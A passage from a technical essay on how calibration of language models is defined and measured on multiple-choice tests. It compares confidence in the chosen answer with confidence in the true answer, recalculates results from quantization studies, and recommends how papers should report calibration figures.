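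The choice of definition also affects comparisons between tuned models and their base models. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) tested six such pairs on MMLU. Instruction tuning and its usual chat format together raised accuracy by about 5 points and ECE by about 16 points on average. Most of the ECE increase came from the tuning, and the chat format added less than 3 points.

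The paper's stated definition of calibration covers all four options, but its figures fit the predicted-class definition better. The tuned Gemma 3 4B was 58% accurate in the chat format. If it gave its chosen letter all the probability, its all-options ECE and its average Brier score per option would both be 0.21, while the predicted-class versions of both would be 0.42. The paper reports 0.42 for both. A reader who accepted the stated definition and compared these results with true all-options figures, such as those in Kadavath and colleagues' charts, would think the tuned models were about twice as badly calibrated as they are.

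Under either definition, tuning made this model's calibration much worse. With *t*, the conclusion would reverse, because a model that is almost certain of every answer has an ECE close to zero. The base model would have a much larger ECE because its probabilities were moderate, even though they were roughly calibrated.

### Quantization and confidence in the true answer

The best published data for comparing *m* and *t* come from a study of quantization, which stores a model's weights at lower precision to save memory. Proskurina and colleagues used GPTQ, which converts the weights to 4 bits one layer at a time and uses sample text to limit the resulting error. They compared each quantized model with its original on six sets of questions. As Jiang and colleagues had done, they multiplied the probabilities of the tokens in each option.

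The paper's main finding is that quantization reduces "confidence regarding true labels", which is the mean of *t*. On HellaSwag, where the model picks the most plausible of four endings to a passage, this mean fell by a statistically significant amount in all four models with about 7 billion parameters. The paper also reports accuracy and the mean of *m*, so the signed gaps can be calculated by subtraction. Each cell gives the value before and after quantization, in percent or percentage points.

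| Model | Accuracy | Mean *m* | Mean *t* | Mean *m* minus accuracy | Mean *t* minus accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 61.30 → 59.77 | 96.85 → 96.89 | 61.14 → 59.73 | +35.55 → +37.12 | −0.16 → −0.04 |
| LLaMA-7B | 56.94 → 53.71 | 96.80 → 96.48 | 56.83 → 53.69 | +39.86 → +42.77 | −0.11 → −0.02 |
| OPT-6.7B | 50.51 → 49.86 | 96.51 → 96.50 | 50.37 → 49.78 | +46.00 → +46.64 | −0.14 → −0.08 |
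| BLOOM-7.1B | 46.49 → 45.38 | 96.26 → 96.30 | 46.24 → 45.23 | +49.77 → +50.92 | −0.25 → −0.15 |

These real models behave like Model B. They were overconfident by 36 to 50 points, yet the mean of *t* differed from accuracy by at most a quarter of a point in every case. Quantization increased the overconfidence in all four models, while the gap calculated from *t* moved slightly closer to zero.

The mean of *t* tracks accuracy here because the models were almost certain of every answer. Mistral-7B's mean *m* was 95.02% on its wrong answers, which implies 98.0% on its right ones. Together with the overall mean of *t*, these figures imply that *t* averaged only 2.7% on the wrong answers. If *t* is nearly 1 on every right answer and nearly 0 on every wrong one, its mean nearly equals accuracy.

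The paper's appendix defines ECE by sorting questions according to "its confidence score in the true class", a practice that seems rare in published work. The HellaSwag results cannot come from that formula. For Mistral-7B, it would give an ECE of at most 2.3%, because true-class confidence averages 2.0 points below 1 on questions the model answers correctly and 2.7 points above 0 on those it gets wrong. The paper reports 34.3%, close to the model's overconfidence of 35.6 points, so the researchers probably used predicted-class confidence, *m*. Some other detail must also differ, because a standard ECE cannot be smaller than the signed gap.

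### How much of the fall is lost accuracy

By the same averages, lost accuracy alone could account for the fall in *t*. For Mistral-7B, *t* averages about 98.0% on questions the model gets right and 2.7% on questions it gets wrong. Each point of lost accuracy should therefore lower the mean of *t* by about 0.95 points, even if the model's confidence on right and wrong answers stays the same. Accuracy fell by 1.53 points, so the mean of *t* should fall by about 1.46 points. The reported fall is 1.41.

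The table repeats this calculation for the other models on HellaSwag and for LLaMA-7B, the model that quantization affected most, on four other sets. OpenBookQA and ARC-Easy contain science questions. All figures are changes in percentage points.

| Model and questions | Accuracy | Mean *m* | Mean *t* | Change in *t* expected from accuracy alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, HellaSwag | −1.53 | +0.04 | −1.41 | −1.46 |
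| OPT-6.7B, HellaSwag | −0.65 | −0.01 | −0.59 | −0.62 |
| BLOOM-7.1B, HellaSwag | −1.11 | +0.04 | −1.01 | −1.05 |
| LLaMA-7B, HellaSwag | −3.23 | −0.32 | −3.14 | −3.08 |
| LLaMA-7B, PIQA | −2.01 | −0.25 | −1.74 | −1.72 |
| LLaMA-7B, OpenBookQA | −4.20 | −0.39 | −2.86 | −2.99 |
| LLaMA-7B, ARC-Easy | −4.29 | −3.08 | −5.21 | −3.17 |
| LLaMA-7B, BoolQ | −2.51 | −6.80 | −5.35 | −1.16 |

In the first six rows, lost accuracy accounts for almost all of the fall, and the expected and reported changes differ by at most 0.13 points. The calculation treats the questions whose answers changed as average ones. It also uses only the net change, so it can't show how many answers also went from wrong to right.

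The last two rows differ from the others, with accuracy explaining about three-fifths of the fall in mean *t* on ARC-Easy and only about a fifth on BoolQ. On BoolQ, LLaMA-7B's mean confidence *m* dropped from 75.75% to 68.95% while its accuracy dropped from 75.05% to 72.54%, so quantization turned a model with almost no signed gap into one that was underconfident by 3.6 points. Mean *t* fell by a similar amount on both datasets, so distinguishing the two cases requires both *m* and accuracy.

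Mean *t* did not always fall, either. On BoolQ, Mistral-7B's accuracy dropped by 0.86 points but its mean *t* did not change, because the model became slightly more confident. For the 1.1-billion-parameter version of BLOOM, accuracy, *m* and *t* all rose.

XStory, the sixth set, is missing from the table because its figures contradict each other. Because each question has two options, LLaMA-7B's accuracy and values of *m* imply a mean *t* of about 74%, but the paper gives 46.9%. The paper's calibration errors for PIQA are also unusable. It reports 44.9% for LLaMA-7B, but the other averages imply an error of at most 23% using *m* or about 6% using *t*. The averages for BoolQ and PIQA are consistent with one another, so these problems don't affect the rows above.

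Proskurina and colleagues also found that quantization changed confidence most on questions where the original model had been least confident, and they propose this as an explanation of the damage. Part of the pattern follows from the softmax. With two options, a small change in the difference between the scores changes a probability *p* in proportion to *p*(1 − *p*), which is almost nine times as large at 0.5 as at 0.97. Quantization would therefore produce this pattern even if it changed the scores equally on every question.

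The paper suggests building temperature scaling into quantization. This could greatly reduce the overconfidence on HellaSwag, most of which existed before quantization, but it would also lower the paper's main measure, "confidence regarding true labels" (mean *t*). If Mistral-7B gave its first choice a probability of 0.613 on every question, matching its accuracy, and split the rest equally among the other choices, its mean *t* would fall from 61% to about 43%. Quantization lowered it by 1.4 points, so by this measure calibrating the model would look far more harmful than quantizing it.

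### Later studies of quantization

*Bits or permutations?* (Khan, L and Misri, 2026) reports *m* and accuracy side by side. Khan, L and Misri tested two small Qwen3 models on four sets of 300 four-option questions. They simulated the simplest form of quantization, which rounds each weight to the nearest available value. They showed each question with its options in eight orders and read the probabilities of the answer letters.

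| Model | Bits per weight | Mean *m* | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 16 | 0.676 | 0.494 | 0.182 | 0.687 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 6 | 0.679 | 0.512 | 0.167 | 0.686 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 4 | 0.683 | 0.351 | 0.332 | 0.560 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 3 | 0.767 | 0.254 | 0.514 | 0.499 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 16 | 0.914 | 0.674 | 0.240 | 0.777 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 4 | 0.902 | 0.618 | 0.284 | 0.750 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 3 | 0.617 | 0.266 | 0.351 | 0.495 |

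At 4 bits, the smaller model lost 14 points of accuracy while its confidence barely changed, so nearly all of the increase in ECE came from the extra wrong answers. At 3 bits, its answers were no better than guesses, and its confidence was higher than before. In every row, ECE equals the mean of *m* minus accuracy, so the models were overconfident in practically every bin.

Khan and colleagues say that their result agrees in direction with the earlier loss of confidence in true labels, but that in their models accuracy drops while confidence in the chosen answer does not. The recalculation above suggests that the same thing happened on HellaSwag, where confidence in the chosen answer also did not drop and *t* fell because more of the chosen answers were wrong.

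They also found that the confident errors probably came from a preference for the first position. At 4 bits, the smaller model chose that position 78% of the time, whatever option was there. Averaging its probabilities over four orders, so that each option appeared once in each position, raised accuracy from 0.351 to 0.477 and reduced ECE from 0.332 to 0.087. It also lowered the mean of *m* to 0.391, which left the model underconfident. Temperature scaling could also have lowered the confidence, but it could not have raised accuracy.

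*Interpreting the Effects of Quantization on LLMs* (Singh and Sajjad, 2025) compared models at 4, 8 and 16 bits on five sets of questions and classification tasks, and measured confidence as the mean of *m*. The effects of quantization on confidence and calibration were mostly small and followed no consistent pattern. Mistral-7B's calibration tended to improve at lower precision, while that of two Qwen models stayed the same or got worse.

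There were larger changes in a few cases. At 4 bits, Llama-2-7B's confidence on a test of toxic language dropped by 13% and its accuracy by 14%. If both figures are percentage points, its signed gap hardly changed despite the large loss of accuracy. Mistral-7B's confidence on HellaSwag dropped by 10%, whereas Proskurina and colleagues had found almost no change for a model of the same name on the same questions. The two studies used different methods to quantize models and read their answers, so neither result shows how much 4-bit storage changes *m* in general.

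Yang, Hou and colleagues (2026) tested eight models on nine question sets in *Target-Aware Calibration Data Selection for Preserving Uncertainty in Quantized Language Models*. Across six representative 4-bit weight quantization methods, accuracy was worse than the original model's in 76–85% of the model and question-set combinations, and ECE was worse in 58–67%. With one common method, accuracy was worse in 85% and ECE in 67%, so in at least 18% of the combinations the model became less accurate without its ECE getting worse.

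They also measured how far the probabilities of all the options moved from those of the original model. This measurement needs no answer key, so it does not require choosing between *m* and *t*. In their example, a model gives two options probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49 before quantization and 0.95 and 0.05 afterwards. The answer is the same, but a program that refers doubtful cases to a person would no longer refer this one. The comparison shows only whether quantization preserved the original model's behaviour, so an exact copy of a badly calibrated model would get a perfect score.

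Discrimination may withstand quantization better than the level of confidence, at least when the loss of precision is mild. In *Quantisation Reshapes the Metacognitive Geometry of Language Models*, Cacioli (2026) gave Llama-3-8B-Instruct the same 3,000 open trivia questions at 16 bits and in a compressed format of about 5 bits. The order of four subject areas by AUROC was the same in both formats. A related measure that adjusts for question difficulty put them in a completely different order. There were only four subjects, and three had AUROCs between 0.668 and 0.680 at 16 bits, so the matching order could be partly luck. Khan and colleagues' results at 4 bits show that AUROC can fall a long way when quantization damages the model severely.

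Cacioli describes the earlier fall in *t* as a shift in the level of confidence, which recalibration can correct. That description fits the LLaMA-7B results on BoolQ, where the model's confidence in its answers fell, but not the HellaSwag results, where the answers had changed. As Yang and colleagues point out, temperature scaling cannot restore the original answers.

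## Arguments for the predicted-class definition, and objections

Studies tend to adopt *m* by citing Guo and colleagues and rarely argue for it. A reconstructed case for it needs about five premises:

1. The confidence should be available before anyone marks the answer.
2. A perfectly calibrated model should have no calibration error.
3. Certainty in wrong answers should increase the error.
4. The confidence should concern the answer people act on.
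5. Different studies should produce comparable results.

### Available before marking

Someone deciding whether to trust an answer can see *m* but not *t*. Finding *t* requires the answer key, and anyone who has the key can check the answer directly.

Evaluators calculate calibration error only after marking, so one could object that they lose nothing by using *t*. But binning by *t* uses the answer key to form the groups. In the framework of *Truthful Calibration Errors for Multi-Class Prediction* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2025), the bins must not depend on which answers turned out to be right. When the evaluator forms the groups without looking at the outcomes, lucky and unlucky answers tend to cancel out within each group, but grouping by *t* separates the lucky answers from the unlucky ones, so they can't cancel.

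### No error for a calibrated model

This premise could be circular, because *m* passes by definition if "calibrated" means calibrated according to *m*. A fairer test uses a model calibrated in the strictest sense, so that every full list of probabilities matches the real frequencies. Such a model has no error according to *m*, and no error when calibration is measured over all options. But the model that always gives 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 had an error of 0.24 according to *t*.

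Lu and colleagues split the requirement in two. A measure is *complete* if a calibrated model's error approaches zero as the test grows, and *sound* if a miscalibrated model's error does not. ECE calculated from *t* is not complete, because the calibrated model's error stays at 0.24 on a test of any size. It is also not sound, because a model that is always certain has zero error however often it is wrong.

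On a real test, even a perfectly calibrated model has some calibration error by chance. Suppose such a model answers 1,000 four-option questions, with values of *m* spread evenly from 0.25 to 1 over ten bins. By a rough calculation, its expected ECE is about 0.03, so an ECE of 0.03 on a test of that size is not evidence of miscalibration.

### A cost for confident mistakes

Calibration on *m* requires that answers with *m* = 1 are always right, so a single mistake at that level violates it. The same mistake doesn't violate calibration on *t*, as the earlier example of an always-certain model showed.

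An evaluator who uses *m* can still miss confident mistakes if the bins are wide. Suppose a bin from 0.9 to 1 contains 50 answers at 1.00, of which four are wrong, and 50 answers at 0.92, all of them right. Mean confidence and accuracy are both 0.96, so the bin's error is zero. Putting the answers at 1.00 in their own bin, as Michael and colleagues did, raises the average error to 0.08.

ECE also does not penalize each mistake separately. If 5% of the answers given with 0.95 confidence are wrong, those mistakes add nothing to ECE, however harmful they are. An evaluator who wants every confident mistake to count should also use log loss or the Brier score.

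All-options calibration also meets these three requirements. The evaluator forms the groups without the answer key, a fully calibrated model has zero calibration error, and confident mistakes still raise the error, though often by less than they do with predicted-class confidence (*m*). The premises so far are therefore good reasons to reject true-class confidence (*t*), but they don't favor *m* over counting every option.

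### The answer people act on

*Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives two reasons why researchers usually measure confidence in the predicted answer: people and programs act on the one answer they receive, and checking every possible answer would be impractical. The second reason applies to free text but not to multiple-choice questions, where the answer key shows whether each option is right or wrong.

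The point about action does apply. If a clinic's software receives "A, 0.90" and proceeds with A, the clinic needs to know how often answers given with 0.90 confidence are right. If the correct option is C, the clinic does the same thing whether the model gave C a probability of 0.08 or 0.01.

This premise also settles which probability to use when a model's chosen letter is not the one it gives the highest probability. That can happen with the 13 models that Freyer, Glauert and colleagues (2026) tested in *Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions*, which return a chosen letter and, separately, a probability for each letter. The researchers kept the returned letter as the answer and used its probability. If people act on the returned letter, this is the right choice, and using the highest probability instead would be a mistake.

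The premise has a limit, though. Some people act on the whole list of probabilities, and for them it supports counting every option.

### Comparable results

Any definition would produce comparable results if everyone used it, so this premise can only support a convention that already exists. The predicted-class definition is such a convention. Besides Freyer and colleagues, two other papers from October 2026 use the probability of the selected answer: *Decision and System One models in rheumatology* (2026) and *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (2026).

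Studies that use the same definition don't necessarily produce fully comparable numbers. Freyer and colleagues put a confidence of exactly 0.90 in the bin that starts at 0.90, while the rheumatology study puts it in the bin that ends there, which matters if models return rounded probabilities. The rheumatology study calls its ten-bin estimates descriptive for this kind of reason. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (Lane, 2025) counts 82 major metrics, so the term "calibration error" alone doesn't specify which one a study used.

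For many well-known models, developers have reported no calibration figures to compare. Hu and colleagues looked for calibration metrics in developers' reports published after the GPT-4 report, including those for GPT-5.5, Claude 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro, and found none. Comparability is a sensible reason to include a figure based on *m*, but it doesn't justify leaving out other figures.

### The abstention rule

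Calibrated values of *m* let a user control the error rate by rejecting some answers. Plaut and colleagues state the rule in general form. Choose the highest acceptable error rate, ε, and accept an answer only if *m* is above 1 − ε. At each level of confidence, the chance that a calibrated model is wrong is 1 − *m*, so

$$P(\text{wrong} \mid m > 1-\varepsilon) = \text{mean of } (1-m) \text{ over the accepted answers} < \varepsilon$$

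Let ε = 0.05. If half the accepted answers have *m* = 0.96 and the other half have *m* = 0.99, the expected error rate is 2.5%, well below the 5% limit.

How much does the guarantee weaken if *m* is only roughly calibrated? Let *a* be the share of answers the user accepts, and suppose the threshold falls on the edge of a bin. The average overconfidence of the accepted answers, multiplied by *a*, cannot exceed the ECE. It follows that

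$$\text{error rate among accepted answers} \le \varepsilon + \frac{\text{ECE}}{a}$$

Suppose a model has an ECE of 0.05, which most papers would call good, and half its answers are accepted. A user who asked for at most 5% errors among the accepted answers could get 15%. This is the worst case, in which all the miscalibration is overconfidence above the threshold. Still, a low ECE is a weaker guarantee than it seems, particularly when the threshold is strict.

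Freyer and colleagues' results show how well the rule holds in practice. They asked 13 models 1,273 four-option medical questions and counted the errors among answers with a probability of at least 0.90. A calibrated model should be wrong on at most 10% of these. The best model was within this limit, with 1.71% wrong (15 of 877 answers), but the worst exceeded it, with 12.77% wrong (96 of 752). A model can pass this test without being calibrated, because underconfident models also pass.

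### Accuracy, calibration and discrimination in 15 models

Plaut and colleagues tested whether chat models meet the rule's condition. The final version of their study, published in 2025, covers 15 models, 13 open and two from OpenAI. They asked each model 21,407 questions from five datasets, including MMLU and HellaSwag, and worded each question in two ways, for a total of 642,210 prompts.

The models had to reply with only a letter. The researchers always took the most likely token, found the answer letter in the response, and recorded its probability as *m*. If they couldn't find a letter, which happened in 0.4% of responses, they set *m* to zero and marked the answer wrong. They calculated the calibration error and AUROC separately for each model, question set and wording, then averaged them so that small question sets counted as much as large ones.

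Most of the models were clearly overconfident, with *m* above 0.95 even where only 60% of their answers were right. If a user applied the abstention rule with ε = 0.05 to such answers, 40% of them would be wrong instead of 5%. The table shows six of the models, with all figures multiplied by 100.

| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon 7B | 29.4 | 7.8 | 52.5 |
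| Mistral 7B | 56.3 | 38.4 | 64.2 |
| Yi 34B | 70.1 | 11.5 | 63.8 |
| Llama 3.0 70B | 78.4 | 22.4 | 81.7 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 80.8 | 9.2 | 83.3 |
| GPT-4o | 86.6 | 16.7 | 84.2 |

Falcon 7B had the lowest calibration error of all 15 models, although its confidence was barely better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. The two large Llama models had similar accuracy and AUROC, but the newer one had less than half the calibration error of the older one.

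Across the 15 models, accuracy had no significant correlation with calibration error (r = −0.07, p = 0.81) but a strong one with AUROC (r = 0.81, p < 0.001). An earlier version with 14 models found correlations of −0.21 and 0.83. The pattern also held when the prompts contained five worked examples, and when the researchers multiplied the probabilities of all the tokens in the response. With the multiplied probabilities, however, the models were no longer consistently overconfident, so the direction of miscalibration depended on how the researchers calculated *m*.

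Plaut and colleagues conclude that discrimination should improve as chat models become more capable, but that calibration should not be expected to. The evidence for the calibration claim is weaker. In a recalculation from the paper's averages, leaving out just Falcon 7B changes the correlation between accuracy and calibration error from −0.07 to −0.39. That is still not significant with 14 models, but it is hardly evidence of no relationship. The correlation between accuracy and AUROC drops only to 0.76. All the models date from 2024 or earlier, and OpenAI's reasoning models are missing because the company did not provide their probabilities.

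Other studies have also found that the three properties can vary separately. Bentegeac and colleagues (2025, *Journal of Medical Internet Research*) report AUROCs from 0.71 for Phi-3-Mini to 0.87 for GPT-4o on medical questions, although every model they tested was imperfectly calibrated. In the rheumatology study, Microsoft-Decision-1 had an AUROC of 0.811 and an ECE of 0.331. *Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records* (2026) reports two models with nearly equal accuracy but different calibration. Llama-3.1-70B was 95.7% accurate with an ECE of 0.123, while Llama-3.3-70B was 95.0% accurate with an ECE of 0.039.

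A study based on *t* could hardly have found this. Suppose two models always give their chosen option a probability of 0.95, but one is right on 60% of questions and the other on 90%.

| | 60% accuracy | 90% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ECE from *m* | 0.35 | 0.05 |
| ECE from *t* | at most 0.05 | at most 0.05 |
| AUROC from *m* | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| AUROC from *t* | 1 | 1 |

The evaluator can see from *m* that one model is far more overconfident than the other and that neither model's confidence distinguishes its right answers from its wrong ones. If the evaluator uses *t* instead, both models look well calibrated and seem to separate right answers from wrong ones perfectly, because *t* is 0.95 on every right answer and at most 0.05 on every wrong one. The mean of *t* would be no better as a measure of calibration, because for models this confident it nearly equals accuracy and would correlate almost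 perfectly with it, whatever the models' calibration.

### Abstaining without calibration

Good discrimination is still useful when calibration is poor, as long as someone has a few labelled questions. Plaut and colleagues gave a model one point for a right answer, none for abstaining, and a penalty of *c* points for a wrong answer. If the chance of being right is *p*, answering is worthwhile when

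$$p - c\,(1-p) > 0, \qquad \text{that is, when } p > \frac{c}{1+c}$$

A calibrated model should therefore answer when *m* is above 1/2 if the penalty is one point, and above 2/3 if it is two. These thresholds don't work for an overconfident model, so the researchers chose each model's threshold using 20 randomly selected questions with known answers.

With a penalty of two points, GPT-3.5 Turbo's score rose from 2.5 to 27.9 points per 100 questions, and it abstained on 46% of them. GPT-4o's score rose only from 59.9 to 61.4, since it made fewer mistakes to begin with. Twenty labelled questions worked almost as well as half the test, but ten did much worse. So calibration saves the user from labelling some questions, which is a modest benefit if 20 are enough. The case for it is stronger where the questions keep changing and the user would have to keep labelling new ones.

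### "*m* is high on right and wrong answers alike"

The failure-prediction research that proposed *t* as a better measure of confidence started from this complaint. The complaint is often true, but it describes a fault in models, and replacing *m* with *t* would hide that fault without changing the models.

The objection is partly right, because reporting ECE alone can make a model like Falcon 7B look good. Reporting AUROC as well fixes this, and AUROC should also be computed from *m*.

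### "The other options matter"

A model might give 0.5 to each of two diseases for one patient, and 0.5 to one disease and about 0.17 to each of three others for another patient. *m* is the same for both, but a doctor might settle the first case with one test that distinguishes the two diseases, while the second needs a wider search. Hu and colleagues distinguish *confidence*, which concerns one specific answer, from *uncertainty*, which concerns how the model's belief is spread over all the answers. They recommend using confidence to decide whether to accept an answer, and uncertainty to decide whether to ask for clarification or help.

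This objection is correct, and the remedy is to measure all-options calibration too. Measuring *t* instead would not solve the problem, because *t* is also a single number per question.

Calibration compares averages, so even measuring it over every option would miss inconsistencies between related questions. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models gave lower confidence to the logically easier of two questions 31% of the time. Common methods of reducing calibration error left these inconsistencies unchanged.

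### "A model can gain by misreporting"

A model's own probabilities determine which option *m* refers to, whereas a weather forecaster can't choose which event to be tested on. Lu and colleagues call a calibration measure *truthful* if forecasters minimize their expected error by reporting their real probabilities. They prove that a squared version of ECE is truthful when the evaluator always scores the same option, such as A, but it is not truthful for *m*.

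In their counterexample, every question has four options whose true probabilities of being correct are 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 and 0. One model reports these probabilities, so its *m* is 0.5 and it is right half the time. A second model reports 0.25 for every option, and its tie-breaking rule picks one of the options with a true probability of 1/4, so its *m* is 0.25 and it is right a quarter of the time. Both models are calibrated according to *m*. But on a test of *n* questions, chance makes accuracy vary more around 50% than around 25%, so the expected squared error is lower for the second model (0.1875/*n*) than for the first (0.25/*n*), even though the second gives worse answers.

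The correction is to add the error rate divided by *n*:

$$\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_b \Bigl(\sum_{i \in b} (m_i - z_i)\Bigr)^2 + \frac{\text{error rate}}{n}$$

Here $z_i$ is 1 if answer *i* is right and 0 if it is wrong. The honest model has an expected error of (0.25 + 0.5)/*n* = 0.75/*n*, and the other has (0.1875 + 0.75)/*n*, or about 0.94/*n*. The correction works in general because a chosen option with a real chance *q* of being right contributes *q*(1 − *q*) from chance variation and 1 − *q* from the correction, which add up to 1 − *q*². This sum falls as *q* rises, so the best strategy is to choose the likeliest option and report its real chance.

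On 1,000 questions, the honest model's disadvantage before the correction is about 0.00006. Overconfidence of 0.10 on every question adds 0.01 to the same measure, over a hundred times as much. For most chat models, the incentive is far too small to affect a comparison.

A related but larger problem is that ordinary ECE can improve when confidence becomes less informative. The calibrated model described earlier, with *m* spread over ten bins, had an expected ECE of about 0.03 on 1,000 questions. If its confidence on every question were instead set to its overall accuracy, all its answers would fall in one bin and its expected ECE would drop to about 0.01. The difference would be larger with more bins, even though the constant confidence would not help users decide which answers to trust.

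Lu and colleagues tested the measures on image classifiers, using CIFAR-100 and applying temperature scaling at every stage of training. They argue that because this left the classifiers roughly calibrated, more informative ones should have lower calibration error regardless of the number of bins. The table covers one small network trained 40 times on different amounts of data. It shows how closely each measure's ranking of the trained versions matched their ranking by classification error. A value of 1 is perfect agreement, and a negative value means that more accurate versions tended to look worse calibrated.

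| Measure | 2,000 bins | 20 bins | 5 bins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ECE from *m* | 0.97 | −0.01 | −0.28 |
| Squared error from *m* | 0.97 | 0.05 | −0.12 |
| Squared error from *m*, corrected | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.27 |
| Squared class-wise error | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.88 |

The correction helped, but the class-wise measure was much more stable. Some of the improvement is automatic because the correction adds the classification error. With 2,000 bins and 5,000 test images, each bin averages two or three images, so those columns mostly reflect chance variation. A sceptic could fairly say that a measure that tracks accuracy this closely no longer measures calibration alone. Lu and colleagues warn that their guarantees may not apply to badly miscalibrated models, and give post-trained language models as a likely example.

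This objection does not support using *t*. Using *t* stops the model from choosing which option the evaluator scores, but the model can then lower its error by reporting certainty every time, which is a much stronger incentive to misreport. If the objection supports any alternative to *m*, it is class-wise calibration.

### "The probabilities mean something else"

*Interpreting Predictive Probabilities* (Baan, Fernández and colleagues, 2024) points out that some researchers read a model's probabilities as its confidence that its answer is correct, while others read them as a prediction of how people's answers would vary. Common explanations of calibration, such as that a 70% event should happen 70% of the time, fit both readings, because the "event" could be the model giving a correct answer or a person choosing a particular label.

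The readings conflict when annotators disagree. Suppose 60% of annotators call a comment offensive and 40% do not, and the model gives those labels 0.6 and 0.4, matching the annotators exactly. If the answer key records only the majority's choice, and every item in the test is like this one, the model is always right with *m* = 0.6, so its ECE is 0.4. Scoring against the key can also hide overconfidence, because a model that gives the majority label 0.9 is only 0.1 below the key but 0.3 above the annotators' share. *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (2026) argues that this kind of discrepancy grows as annotators disagree more.

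On an exam question with a settled answer, informed people agree, so the target under the second reading is 1 for the correct option and 0 for the rest. One of the distances that Baan and colleagues mention for comparing a model with people is total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute differences. Here the true option contributes 1 − *t*, and the other options together contribute the same amount:

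$$\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_k |p_k - y_k| = \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[(1-t) + (1-t)\bigr] = 1-t$$

This is probably the best justification for comparing *t* with 1, as Raman and colleagues did in their description of ECE. But the comparison measures how far the model is from someone who knows every answer, not whether the model's confidence is justified given the information it has, which is what calibration is meant to measure.

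Baan and colleagues also argue that one set of probabilities shouldn't have to serve both purposes. They would keep a model's probabilities for variation between people and train a separate component to predict the model's errors, because ordinary training on single labels doesn't reward a model for representing uncertainty about its own correctness. That seems too strong for multiple-choice questions. Ordinary training minimises log loss, and when a model can't determine the answer, its expected loss is lowest if its probabilities match how often each option is correct. Kadavath and colleagues' well-calibrated base models are evidence that ordinary training can produce such probabilities. Baan and colleagues' argument is more convincing for chat models, whose later training has different objectives.

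Baan and colleagues also accept that testing a property can be useful even if nobody designed the model to have it. That justifies measuring the calibration of *m*, provided the answer key has one defensible answer per question. *Express Your Doubts* (2026), a later position paper, broadens their point by arguing that different uses of a language model call for different output probabilities, which may conflict.

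### What a paper should state

A single symbol can leave readers unsure which definition a paper used. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) defines $y_i$ as the true label and then describes confidence as the score for class $y_i$, which would be *t*. The *y* may just be missing a hat, but readers can't tell from the formula. *Decision Models as Judges* avoids the problem by saying in words that confidence is the probability of the predicted label. As Pavlovic notes, the exact meaning of calibration depends on the definition, so writing "we report ECE" doesn't fully tell readers what was measured.

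A paper should give the following details:

- **The option.** Say whose probability counts as confidence, in words as well as symbols. If the chosen answer might not be the most likely option, say which one the evaluator used.
- **The read-out.** Say whether the number is a token probability or one the model wrote down, whether it comes before or after any reasoning, and whether the evaluator rescaled it over the options.
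- **The key.** Say whether "correct" means a settled answer or a majority vote.
- **The bins.** Give their number, whether they have equal widths or equal numbers of answers, and which bin a boundary value goes in. If the figure is an average over question sets, give the weights.
- **Unusable responses.** Plaut and colleagues counted them as wrong answers with zero confidence. Freyer and colleagues counted them as wrong for accuracy but left them out of the confidence analysis. Either is defensible, but they produce different numbers.

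Papers should report accuracy, mean *m* and AUROC next to the ECE. Readers can then calculate the signed gap from accuracy and mean *m*, and check that the ECE isn't smaller than the gap. This check would have exposed some of the inconsistent figures in the quantization results. A paper that also reports the mean of *t* should call it "mean probability of the correct option" and keep "confidence" for *m*.

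Stating the definition takes two sentences, for example: "Confidence is the probability of the letter the model chose, rescaled so that the probabilities of the four letters sum to 1. ECE compares mean confidence with the share of chosen letters that match the answer key, in each of ten bins of equal width that include their upper limits."
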